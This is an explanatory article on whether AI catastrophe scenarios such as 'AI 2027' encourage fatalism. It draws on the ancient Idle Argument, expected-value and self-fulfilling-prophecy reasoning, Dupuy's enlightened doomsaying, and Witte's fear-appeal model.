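# Fatalism and inevitability framing in AI catastrophe scenarios

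## AI catastrophe scenarios and the worry that they breed fatalism

An AI catastrophe scenario is a step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence could cause a disaster for humanity, such as extinction or the permanent loss of human control. People who write these scenarios usually want to prevent the ending they describe. Critics worry that the scenarios may have the opposite effect by encouraging fatalism, the belief that an outcome will come about regardless of what people do. They trace this risk to inevitability framing, which means telling a story so that its outcome appears certain whatever anyone does. Readers who think the bad ending is certain have little reason to work against it, and may give up, look away or join in.

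The most discussed example, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The AI Futures Project, the small research nonprofit that produced it, outlines the story in *Our first project*. The story starts in 2025, with AI agents on the rise in 2026 and coding completely automated in early 2027. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, follows in late 2027. The story then splits into two branches, one ending in AI takeover and the other in "utopia (sort of)". *AI 2027* reached well beyond the usual readers of AI forecasts. Gary Marcus noted in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* (2025) that Vice President Vance "claims to have read it".

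### Four claims in one word

People in this debate use "inevitable" for at least four claims: that someone will build powerful AI, that powerful AI will cause a catastrophe if anyone builds it, that nobody can change this, and that it will happen by a given date. Torres (2026) makes similar distinctions about human extinction in general in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, asking separately whether it is possible, how probable it is, whether it could happen soon, and whether it is inevitable in the long run.

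A writer can hold one of the four claims and reject the rest. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls humanity's transition to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". But he denies that misalignment (an AI system acting on aims its makers did not intend) is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles", and thinks the odds of coming through are good. He thus accepts the claim that the technology will arrive but rejects the claims of catastrophe and helplessness. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by contrast, predict catastrophe in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but only if someone builds the technology, so a reader can fully accept the prediction and still campaign to prevent that.

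A scenario's dates can be separated from its other claims just as easily. Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that 2027 was the "modal (most likely) year" for the *AI 2027* forecasters. Their medians, the years by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were "somewhat longer". In January 2026, Kokotajlo and his collaborators moved their forecasts to the early 2030s for autonomous AI research and to about 2034 for superintelligence, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). Kokotajlo did not withdraw the warning, but treated the extra years as time to act.

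Claims that catastrophe is "very likely", "certain unless we act" and plain "certain" also differ from one another. Alexander's own odds of human extinction by AI, as Pinker reports them, run from one in five to one in three, which makes survival much more likely. "Certain unless we act" is a stronger claim about the danger, but it is the opposite of fatalism because it implies that action would change the result. A fatalist believes that the chance of disaster is close to 100% whatever people do. Someone who puts it at 90% without a serious effort to prevent it and 60% with one is very gloomy but has strong reason to make the effort.

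A scenario that dates each step by month can feel like a timetable to readers, whatever its authors say about their median forecasts. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, observes that people love concrete, vivid stories and judge their probability badly. To illustrate how improbable a long chain of events can be, he supposes that *AI 2027* needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, which gives a combined chance of about 4 in 100 billion. His assumptions now look less plausible. In 2025 he doubted that AI agents would soon advance AI research, but by January 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI wrote much of Anthropic's code and substantially sped up work on its next systems. The calculation also covers only one exact sequence of events, so it is a poor guide to the overall chance of catastrophe. His point about how people judge vivid stories still holds despite these problems.

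### The feared responses, and what would count as evidence

Critics fear despair, disengagement and acceleration, and each would leave different traces.

Despair is the loss of hope that things can still go well, and the distress that brings. Good evidence of it would be a rise in hopelessness scores after people read a scenario, or people dropping plans to study, save or have children because they no longer expect a future. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a software developer who wrote of living in "a third world country", asked in a comment, "Just lie down and die?" That is despair or something close to it, but the developer also asked what "a simple human" can do, so the comment can equally be read as a request for instructions. One comment doesn't show how common the feeling was or what the developer did next.

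Disengagement means ceasing to pay attention to a threat or to act on it, whether or not the person is distressed, so measures of mood can miss it. Evidence of disengagement would be that people who encountered the scenario read about the issue, write to legislators, donate or vote on it less than similar people who did not. The comparison is necessary because most people were doing nothing about AI risk beforehand, so their inaction afterward does not show that they disengaged.

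The acceleration response is the conclusion that since powerful AI cannot be stopped, one may as well help build it or build it faster. Taking a job at an AI laboratory or lobbying for looser rules is an example only if the person gives as a reason that AI cannot be stopped. People also join laboratories for money, out of ambition, or because they expect AI to do a great deal of good. Marcus argues that *AI 2027* is probably speeding up the race its authors want to slow. He thinks such stories work as marketing for AI companies, since they make human-level AI look imminent to investors. He also thinks plots about rivalry between the United States and China strengthen the hawks in both countries. Neither effect depends on fatalism, because an investor who expects a profit and a general who fears losing both believe that their actions matter. Only his further charge, that scaring people makes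 superintelligence seem "inevitable, and unstoppable", is about fatalism.

### Who voices the worry

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made this complaint years before *AI 2027*. In a newspaper essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he says that false alarms can cause disasters, as with the invasion of Iraq, and that exotic threats draw worry away from climate change and nuclear weapons, which deserve it. The "greatest danger of all", he says, is that reasonable people will conclude the species is finished. "If humanity is screwed, why sacrifice anything to reduce potential risks?" After a critic attacked the passage, Pinker wrote in an email that the "screwed" line was there to introduce "fatalism and its dangers". The email appears in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019).

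In Pinker's version of the worry, fatalism mainly harms work on problems other than AI. His examples of abandoned effort concerned fossil fuels and nuclear policy. At the time, he classed extinction by AI with the Y2K computer bug, as a threat that would come to nothing.

He cited a 2013 survey as evidence that gloom turns people inward, but the full results are more interesting than his use of them. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports the answers of 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They were asked how likely it was that "our existing way of life" would end within 100 years, and how likely it was that humans would be wiped out. They were also asked whether they agreed with several statements about the future. The table gives the percentage who agreed, split by how likely people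 thought each outcome was.

| Statement | Way of life ends: under 50% | Way of life ends: 50% or more | Humans wiped out: under 50% | Humans wiped out: 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and those we love | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
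| Hope rests with a growing global movement | 70 | 66 | 69 | 65 |

Pinker correctly reported that a majority of the pessimists, 52%, agreed with the statement about looking after one's family. He did not mention that 42% of the less pessimistic agreed as well, or that 79% of the pessimists also wanted to transform the way people live. Respondents could agree with both statements, and at least 31% of the pessimists must have done so. Agreement with the statement nearest to disengagement, about enjoying life and not worrying, was slightly lower with one kind of pessimism and higher with the other. People who thought extinction likelier also reported somewhat more concern about global problems, which suggests they had not disengaged, although it is easier to be concerned than to act.

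By autumn 2026, Pinker was criticising AI doom scenarios directly. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most "doomer" scenarios "preposterous", and his subtitle grants that the dangers of AI are real "but doomerism may be counterproductive". His November essay begins with the extinction ending of *AI 2027*, though the odds he quotes there from Alexander suggest that Alexander does not think doom is inevitable. Pinker's claims that the scenarios are preposterous and that doomerism may be counterproductive need separate evidence, because an absurd scenario could be harmless and an accurate one could still demoralise people.

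Amodei, worried about the effect on AI safety, tells readers to avoid "doomerism" and describes the belief that doom is inevitable as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". This is a worry about fatalism, but the harm he goes on to describe came from a backlash. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He says this led to a backlash, then polarisation and gridlock. A campaigner would need more persuasive evidence to reach people who rejected the warning in that backlash, but a believable way to avoid catastrophe to reach fatalists, who have accepted the warning too completely.

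Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects to Amodei's use of the "doomerism" label and accuses him of "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". The complaint has some merit, because Amodei's definition of doomerism includes a quasi-religious way of thinking as well as a belief in certain doom, and a person can sound apocalyptic while giving careful odds. Amodei also heads a company that builds the technology, and the acceleration response starts from his premise that its arrival is inevitable.

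eWeek reports that unnamed critics fear dramatic timelines could foster fatalism or encourage "reckless acceleration" in the name of winning a race. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responds to a former AI company employee who said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus says that a constant focus on such outcomes "has made the situation worse".

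### The case for frightening people

One reply to the worry about fatalism is that the danger may be real. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) argues that each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level, and that AI will therefore eventually pass it. If he is right about this and about the danger that follows, a warning that depresses some of its readers may still be worth giving. Pinker concedes that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real". That holds for whether the warning is true, but readers' emotions still affect whether it works.

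Many people have not reacted much. Marcus, despite his criticism, mostly praises the aim of stirring up fear "so that people will get off of their couches and act". He wrote in 2025 that the United States had passed almost no legislation on AI risk. Amodei complains that some American policymakers deny that any AI risks exist, and says his own essay is an attempt to "jolt people awake". On this view, the usual problem is indifference, and a mild warning will not overcome it.

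In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a letter demanding a pause in AI development, and some of the field's founders warned publicly of extinction. Then, according to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), "we moved on" and started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. People who think doom talk causes disengagement can cite this change, as can those who think people under-react, although the warnings were strong. But neither theory may be needed to explain the change, because chatbots also became useful in the meantime.

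Better support for the alarmists comes from research on apocalyptic belief. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* summarises surveys of more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada by Matthew Billet and colleagues. The surveys separately measured how near people thought the end was, whether humans or divine forces would cause it, how much personal control they felt, and whether the end would be good or bad. In the American data, people who believed the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action against them. People who believed divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention. These are attitudes towards global risks in general, and supporting a measure in a questionnaire doesn't require acting on it, but the pattern is a reason to distinguish "soon" from "nothing can be done" when judging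 a scenario.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophers can establish whether effort would be pointless if doom were certain, but they cannot predict from this what readers of catastrophe scenarios will do, because people often fail to act on what their beliefs imply.

Surveys show how common a belief is and which attitudes go along with it, but rarely what causes what. Pessimism may have turned the people Randle and Eckersley surveyed towards their families, or people already absorbed in private troubles may have become more pessimistic about the world. Something else, such as losing a job, could have caused both.

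Experimenters deal with this by randomly assigning participants to read either a story of certain doom or something else. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average in age, politics, temperament and every other trait, measured or not. If they differ after reading by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference.

To say how large the difference is, researchers often use the effect size d:

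d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average, and d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose scores on a hopelessness scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, and people who read the doom story average 54 while the rest average 50. Then d is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2, which researchers usually call small; 0.5 is medium. At 0.2 the groups overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the doom readers score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. At 0.5 the share is about 69%. A small effect can still be important when millions of people read the story, and a medium one can fade within a week, so it matters when the experimenters took their measurements and whether they recorded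 feelings, intentions or actions.

Records of conduct, such as readers' comments, donations, career moves and the statements of AI developers, capture real behaviour over months and years. But they lack a comparison group, because nobody can observe what the same people would have done had *AI 2027* never appeared. People who write comments or explain their careers in public are also not typical readers. These records still matter most for studying the acceleration response, because experimenters cannot randomly assign people to found AI companies.

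## Whether a likely or certain catastrophe makes effort pointless

Someone who stops trying to prevent an AI catastrophe because it is bound to come is relying on very old reasoning. Greek philosophers called it the *argos logos*, or Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything. Cicero sets it out in *De Fato* ("On Fate"), which the website Logic Museum prints in Latin and English. A sick person is wondering whether to call a doctor:

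1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated to do one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that one can make the argument without appealing to fate, by assuming only that the sentence "You will recover" has always been either true or false.

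Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument because, he said, some events are fated only together with others. The English translation calls these events "condestinate". If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he cannot do so "whether or not he has an opponent". In the same way, the patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover.

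The entry on fatalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this reply "seems exactly right", since the patient may be fated to recover as a result of seeing the doctor, but acknowledges that the exact mistake is hard to find in the version of the argument that doesn't mention fate. One plausible explanation is that "whether or not you call a doctor" is ambiguous. It may mean only that we are taking the recovery as settled, which leaves open whether a doctor helps bring it about. Or it may mean that the patient would have recovered without a doctor. Only the second meaning would make the call pointless, and it does not follow from the fact that the patient will recover.

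Arguments for fatalism often contain a related mistake. It is necessarily true that if there will be a sea battle tomorrow, then there will be one. But as the textbook chapter *Fatalism* explains, this does not make the battle itself necessary. Similarly, even if someone knew that AI would destroy humanity in 2040, it would not follow that nobody could have stopped it.

Carneades, a later sceptic, thought Chrysippus's reply careless and attacked fate itself. He argued that if prior causes produce everything, then nothing is in our power; but something is in our power, so fate does not govern everything. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends another ancient version of the Idle Argument as a fair objection to the Stoics. But these disputes are about whether anybody really chooses anything. If nobody does, that applies to the laboratory director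 who decides to build a dangerous system as much as to the campaigner who tries to prevent it, so the campaigner has no special reason to quit.

Chrysippus allowed that some events are fixed whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is the day of Socrates's death, which O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls "quite inapt", because the date depends on what Socrates does. An asteroid too large to deflect would be a better example. An AI catastrophe is different because people would have to build the AI first. To show that it will happen whatever anyone does, a writer has to show that the things people could do to prevent it would fail.

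### What one percentage point is worth

Most forecasters give a probability below 100%, and a high one may still seem to make effort hardly worthwhile. Suppose one campaign cuts the chance of catastrophe from 95% to 94% and another cuts it from 20% to 19%. The benefit of either is:

benefit = (risk without the campaign − risk with it) × what is at stake

Both campaigns reduce the risk by one percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, that reduction saves 80 million lives on average, whether the risk started high or low. The campaign that starts at 95% risk raises the chance of survival from 5% to 6%, an increase of a fifth, though it may feel hopeless because so much danger remains.

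A high risk of catastrophe does weaken the case for other plans, such as saving for a pension, which is useful only to someone who lives to collect it. If the chance of catastrophe before retirement is 20%, the saver has at most an 80% chance of benefiting, and if it is 95%, at most 5%. A person who expects catastrophe may therefore reasonably stop saving for old age, but the same calculation gives no reason to stop campaigning to prevent it, and they could put some of that money towards the campaign.

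### When a high probability does count against effort

Cutting the risk by one percentage point may be harder when it starts at 95% than when it starts at 20%. Suppose a campaign of a given size doubles the odds of survival, meaning the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe. At a 95% risk, the campaign raises the odds from 5:95 to 10:95, which lowers the risk to about 90.5%. The table gives the result for other starting points.

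| Risk before the campaign | Risk after it | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 8.9 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 |

On this assumption, the campaign achieves most when the outcome is in real doubt, so a person choosing between causes could reasonably prefer one where the risk is 50% to one where it is 95%. But the campaign achieves about twice as much at 95% as at 5%. Anyone who gives up at 95% because the campaign would gain too little should be even more willing to give up at 5%.

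Whether effort is worthwhile depends partly on why the probability of catastrophe is high. A forecaster may put it at 95% because hardly anyone has tried to prevent the catastrophe, in which case easy, effective measures may remain untried. If the forecast is 95% because thousands of able people have tried for years and failed, that is evidence that the next attempt will fail too.

The number of separate dangers also matters. Suppose AI could destroy humanity in two independent ways and a campaigner can work on only one. If the other has a 10% chance of killing everyone, each percentage point the campaigner cuts from the first risk adds 0.9 points to humanity's chance of survival. If the other has a 90% chance, the same cut adds only 0.1 points. A person who believes there are many separate routes to disaster therefore has reason to doubt the value of closing just one.

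Effort can also be wasted if it works only when others join in. Suppose ten laboratories could make the world safer by pausing, but only if all ten do it. A director who thinks each of the other nine has an independent 90% chance of joining puts the chance that all nine will join at 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If the director thinks each has a 50% chance, the figure is 0.2%. The laboratory gives up the same amount by pausing in both cases, but the expected benefit is almost 200 times smaller in the second. The argument that someone else will build it anyway is strongest in situations like this. But the other nine directors are making the same calculation, and if they all expect the pause to fail, that expectation alone will make it fail.

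### Forecasts that change their own chances

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton called such cases self-fulfilling prophecies. In his best-known example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe it rush to withdraw their money, and the bank collapses, making the rumour true.

In a self-defeating prophecy, by contrast, people believe the forecast and act in ways that make it fail. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the inhabitants repent, and God spares them. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks Jonah had earlier run away to avoid the embarrassment of a failed prophecy, according to *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), an article on Dupuy's work and climate catastrophe.

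The German philosopher Karl Jaspers said that people who are certain of war help to bring it about by their certainty, and that people who are certain of peace grow careless and drift into war without wanting it. Dupuy quotes the passage in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020).

A small model shows how belief can push the danger up or down. Suppose that:

chance of catastrophe = *r* + *k* × share of people who call it inevitable

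Here *r* is the chance of catastrophe if nobody calls it inevitable, and *k* is how much that chance would change if everybody did. Suppose also that people respond to the level of danger, so that if the chance is 32% this year, 32% of them call the catastrophe inevitable next year.

In an imaginary "discouraged" society, people who think catastrophe is inevitable stop resisting it, so *r* is 20% and *k* is plus 60 points. In an imaginary "alarmed" society, people who say "inevitable" are frightened into action, whatever the word strictly implies, so *r* is 80% and *k* is minus 60 points. Nobody in either society calls the catastrophe inevitable in the first year.

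| Year | Risk in the discouraged society | Risk in the alarmed society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 39% | 61% |
| 4 | 44% | 44% |
| 5 | 46% | 54% |
| Eventually | 50% | 50% |

In the discouraged society, more people give up each time the risk rises, which raises it further. The risk ends at 50%, and 30 of those percentage points exist only because people gave up when they believed the risk was high. In the alarmed society, frightened people quickly bring the risk down from 80% to 32%. Then they relax and it climbs back to 61%. The swings shrink until the risk settles at 50%. It doesn't stay lower because people stop working to reduce it once they are no longer afraid.

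A discouraged society and an alarmed one could both reach an even chance of disaster, with half the people in each calling it inevitable. Yet each new believer raises the risk in the discouraged society by giving up, and lowers it in the alarmed society by working to prevent the disaster. Whether doom stories do harm therefore depends on how people act once they believe them, and can't be judged only from how many people expect doom or how likely it is.

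Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, stresses that predictions can be self-fulfilling. When a technology executive predicts that AI will be doing your job next year, companies that believe it buy the product and reorganise around it, which makes the prediction come true. The notes to *Beware the AI Prophets*, an episode of The Maybe's podcast with Véliz, describe such a forecast as "a command disguised as a description". The argument is convincing about jobs, because the executive is mostly predicting that companies will buy the product. It is harder to apply to extinction, because belief in doom could draw people into a race to build AI or lead them to demand that governments stop one.

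In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) advises readers who encounter a claim that AI has more than a 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030 to ask who is making it, who stands to gain, and what evidence there is. These are good questions. Véliz also points to the "abysmal" record of predictions about disruptive technology, but that record should also lower confidence in reassuring forecasts.

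### Prophecies made in order to fail

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when a technology could threaten humanity's existence, people should give the worse forecast more weight than the better one. He reasoned that evolution makes small changes, so life can survive the harmful ones, while a powerful technology makes large changes that people may be unable to reverse. He also thought that people may gamble with their own lives but have no right to risk the existence of humanity in the hope of improving it.

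Jonas's rule is to act on the worse forecast, so one can follow it while thinking the catastrophe unlikely. It assumes that acting helps. The difficulty is deciding which forecast is worse. A general who believes that losing an AI race would be the end of everything could cite the rule as a reason to go faster.

Jonas also defended alarmists whose disasters never arrive. "To have been wrong may have been their merit," he wrote, in a passage Dupuy quotes in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. That is fair to a prophet like Jonah, whose warning helped prevent the disaster. But a prophet who was simply mistaken can make the same defense, and we cannot tell which kind he was from the absence of a disaster.

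Dupuy goes further than Jonas. He thinks people fail to act because they cannot believe what they already know. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom war had seemed both probable and impossible until Germany declared it in 1914. Dupuy blames the ordinary picture of time as a branching tree, in which disaster lies on one branch among many and so never feels real. His remedy, "enlightened doomsaying", is to imagine looking back on the catastrophe as something that has already happened. In *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a review of the English edition of Dupuy's 2002 book on the idea, Childs sees it as a way to break the paralysis over climate change.

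Dupuy illustrates the method with the philosopher Günther Anders's version of the Noah story. Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, comes into the city dressed in mourning. People ask who has died, and he tells them they have. When they ask when it happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false".

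The obvious objection is that the method undercuts itself. If the flood is inevitable, the carpenter is wasting his time, and if the ark can make the prophecy false, the flood was never inevitable. Dupuy raises a form of this objection himself in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*. He compares the doomsayer with France's economic planners, who tried to describe a future so attractive and believable that people would bring it about. The doomsayer tries to describe one so repulsive and believable that people will prevent it. But if they succeed, the future they based their actions on never happens.

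His solution is to add the words "barring an accident". The future still contains the catastrophe, but only with a very small probability, ε, and people otherwise prevent it. He argues that they succeed only because ε is greater than zero, since a catastrophe with no place in the future could not deter anyone. He suggests that the Cold War may have worked like this, with dozens of near misses keeping people from growing complacent about nuclear war. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the 1960s, concluded from the same history that "we lucked out", and we can't tell from the near misses which of them is right.

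The alarmed society supports part of Dupuy's solution, since some people relaxed as the danger fell and the remaining danger kept the others working. But that model uses ordinary probabilities and needs no fixed future. Dupuy also says that for a disaster such as nuclear war, ε should be as small as possible, even infinitesimal, and it is hard to see why so small a risk would move people to act if they ignored a large one. Dupuy would answer that ε is a feature of a single, partly indeterminate future and does not measure the chance of taking one branch over another. That may make the theory consistent, but it doesn't help someone who has to write a warning. Most readers will take the warning to mean either that catastrophe is certain, which invites the Idle Argument, or that it is very unlikely, which makes it easy to dismiss.

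Dupuy himself objects to telling people that catastrophe is certain. He criticises the French "collapsologists", who predict the fall of industrial civilisation. One of them, Yves Cochet, wrote that collapse was certain by about 2030 and that people could now change its course only marginally. Dupuy replies that such announcements discourage people from acting and so make the disaster more likely. Some collapsologists had credited him with the claim that treating catastrophe as certain gives the best chance of avoiding it, which he calls an "absurdity".

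His position depends on separating what is necessary from what is certain. As Declerck and Macraigne (2025) put it in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, the catastrophe must appear inevitable so that people take it seriously, but remain indeterminate so that they do not sink into "paralyzing fatalism". They consider his quarrel with the collapsologists largely a misunderstanding. If specialists can misread the distinction, the public is unlikely to understand it better.

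*Diabolical Diagramming* describes a simpler "toy" version of the theory that avoids the contradiction. In this version, catastrophe will certainly come one day, but people can keep postponing it. Everyone faces their own death this way, and sick people still call doctors. Dupuy worries that even this version could lead people to conclude they might as well do nothing. The article objects that his full theory needs wide agreement, including from companies that profit from fossil fuels, and that having to win them over may discourage people from starting. It recommends telling people who face powerful opponents that the future is still undecided.

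According to the same article, Dupuy thinks a theory of time should be "not true, but useful". Andy Masley's October 2026 essay, *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options from a buffet*, is a good response to that attitude, although he is mainly criticizing his own optimism. Its subtitle is "The world doesn't react to the vibes we want to give off". Masley admits he is drawn to the view that AI will make the world very strange without endangering it, largely because of the kind of person that view would make him. He says the same impulse would have led him to play down both world wars before they happened.

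This applies equally to a pessimist who calls doom inevitable to sound hard-headed. It is also consistent with Merton's example of a bank ruined by depositors withdrawing their money, since a depositor who felt gloomy but left the money in did the bank no harm.

Masley was a teacher when Covid arrived. He had spent a lot of time talking students out of the belief that climate change would wipe out society within a few years, but the spread of the virus convinced him that schools would close. About a week and a half before his school closed, while most of his colleagues were still laughing at the idea, he started telling his class to take their things home every day.

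## How fear leads to action or to defence: the extended parallel process model

Masley took the early news about Covid seriously when most of his colleagues did not. Psychologists have tried since at least the 1950s to explain why one person acts on a warning that another ignores or resents. They have mostly studied fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to make people act against it, such as pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. A leading theory is the extended parallel process model (EPPM), which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news* (2026) still describes it as the predominant framework for predicting how people respond to health warnings.

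### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

In the drive model, the oldest of these theories, fear motivates people in the way thirst does. As Shen and Dillard explain in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* (2014), a frightened person looks for relief, and whatever brings relief is rewarding. A smoker who is frightened by a leaflet and feels better after deciding to quit is likely to stick to the decision, but throwing the leaflet away can also bring relief.

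In 1970 Howard Leventhal separated these two reactions. Danger control, which he called "a problem-solving process", means working out what to do about the danger. Fear control means trying to reduce the fear itself, for instance by avoiding reminders or trying to "dull awareness of external danger". The two can interfere with each other, since someone who avoids thinking about lung cancer will not ring a clinic. Leventhal did not settle when one reaction would prevail over the other.

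Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, from 1975, concentrated on how bad and how likely people believe a danger is, and whether they believe the protective action works, which is called response efficacy. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, added self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the action. They gave 153 student smokers made-up essays that varied in how likely and how serious they made smoking-related disease sound, how much quitting would help, and how able the reader was to control the habit. The theory also includes the costs of protecting oneself and the rewards of not doing so (Balla and Hagger, 2024, *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*).

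Witte wanted to explain contradictory results. In many studies, more frightening messages persuaded people more, but in others, persuasion rose with fear and then fell, or the message backfired. Witte argued in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* that existing theories could explain the first pattern but not the others. She kept Leventhal's two processes and used beliefs like those in Rogers's theory to predict which would dominate.

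### The model step by step

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements that people make about a warning. They first assess the perceived threat, which combines severity (how much harm the danger would do) with susceptibility (how likely it is to reach them). If the threat seems trivial or remote, they stop there and do nothing.

Her example is radon, a gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American health officials said 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, and the remedy was fairly easy, but the public barely responded. People underestimated how serious radon was and thought their own homes had less of it than average. Those who thought their home probably had a serious problem were more inclined to test.

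When the threat seems high, people then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can do it. Witte describes them as weighing efficacy against the threat. As long as efficacy seems greater, they control the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen. If the threat seems greater, they control their fear instead. Perceived threat therefore determines how strongly people respond, while perceived efficacy determines whether they control the danger or their fear.

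In Witte's model, the critical point is where threat begins to outweigh efficacy. People who are very confident in the remedy never reach it, so frightening them more only makes them act more. People with no confidence reach it at once. People with moderate confidence act on a moderate warning but give up when the warning becomes more frightening and the remedy stays the same. Witte uses this to explain the studies in which persuasion rose and then fell as fear increased.

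The model is therefore compatible with both sides of the argument about AI doom. Someone who has never taken AI risk seriously, like the householder who ignores radon, may need to hear more about the threat. But people who already lie awake over it may need to hear about a remedy, and a more vivid description of catastrophe could make things worse.

### What fear control looks like

Witte lists three forms of fear control. Defensive avoidance means refusing to think about the danger. Denial, or minimising, means deciding that the warning is exaggerated. Reactance is anger at being manipulated, usually aimed at the messenger. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) uses a slightly different list that includes reappraisal, which means finding a reason why the danger will not be so bad. One of its questionnaire items was "the doctors will find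 a cure".

Avoidance is plainly disengagement. *Perceived threat and fear responses to e-cigarette warning label messages*, an analysis of 16 focus groups, classed as avoidance both disengaging from a warning and saying it would have no effect on anybody. Reappraisal can also produce disengagement. A reader who trusts that clever people will solve AI safety can close the browser tab without any distress.

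Denial may also lead to inaction, but it is nearly the opposite of fatalism, since a person who calls *AI 2027* overblown doesn't believe its bad ending. An angry reader may keep reading and arguing for months.

Despair is missing from these lists. A despairing reader still believes the warning, thinks about it and feels terrible, so any attempt to control the fear has failed. Fatalism is one of the causes of fear control rather than a form of it, because a fatalist thinks that every action has a response efficacy of zero. The model predicts what a fatalist will do next, but it can't show whether a given scenario makes readers fatalistic. To find that out, researchers would have to measure readers' beliefs before and after they read it.

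The forms of fear control may also differ from one another more than the model implies. Moussaoui and colleagues analysed answers from 230 people in Mexico and Chile who had taken an online course about preventing chronic disease. Those who wanted to avoid thinking about the risks had weaker intentions to change their habits, as the EPPM predicts, but denial and reappraisal were not linked to weaker intentions. People with more confidence in the remedy also denied the information more, although the model predicts they would deny it less.

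### Scoring two readers

Witte turned the weighing of threat and efficacy into a subtraction, which she calls the discriminating value:

discriminating value = perceived efficacy − perceived threat

A positive value predicts danger control and a negative one predicts fear control. Suppose Ruth and Tom read the same AI catastrophe scenario and then rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The statements and scores are invented.

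| Statement | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe is likely in my lifetime | 4 | 4 |
| I am personally at risk from it | 4 | 4 |
| It would do enormous harm | 7 | 7 |
| The harm would be permanent | 6 | 6 |
| **Perceived threat** | **21** | **21** |
| Strict laws on AI would reduce the danger | 6 | 2 |
| Agreements between countries would reduce it | 5 | 3 |
| I am able to help bring such measures about | 6 | 1 |
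| I know how to start | 7 | 2 |
| **Perceived efficacy** | **24** | **8** |
| **Efficacy minus threat** | **+3** | **−13** |

The model predicts that Ruth will campaign, and that Tom will avoid the subject, dismiss the scenario or get annoyed with the people who wrote it. But Ruth and Tom agree exactly about how dangerous AI is, so a pollster who asked only for their odds of catastrophe would find no difference between them.

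Witte tested the formula on 40 students and then on another 146, all of whom had read an AIDS prevention message. In both groups, students with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms. They also reported stronger intentions to use them and, in the larger group, more use six weeks later, but the differences in intentions and use were small enough to be chance. Witte called the statistical support weak. The tests also compared students by the beliefs they happened to hold, so even a strong result would not have shown that the beliefs caused the behaviour.

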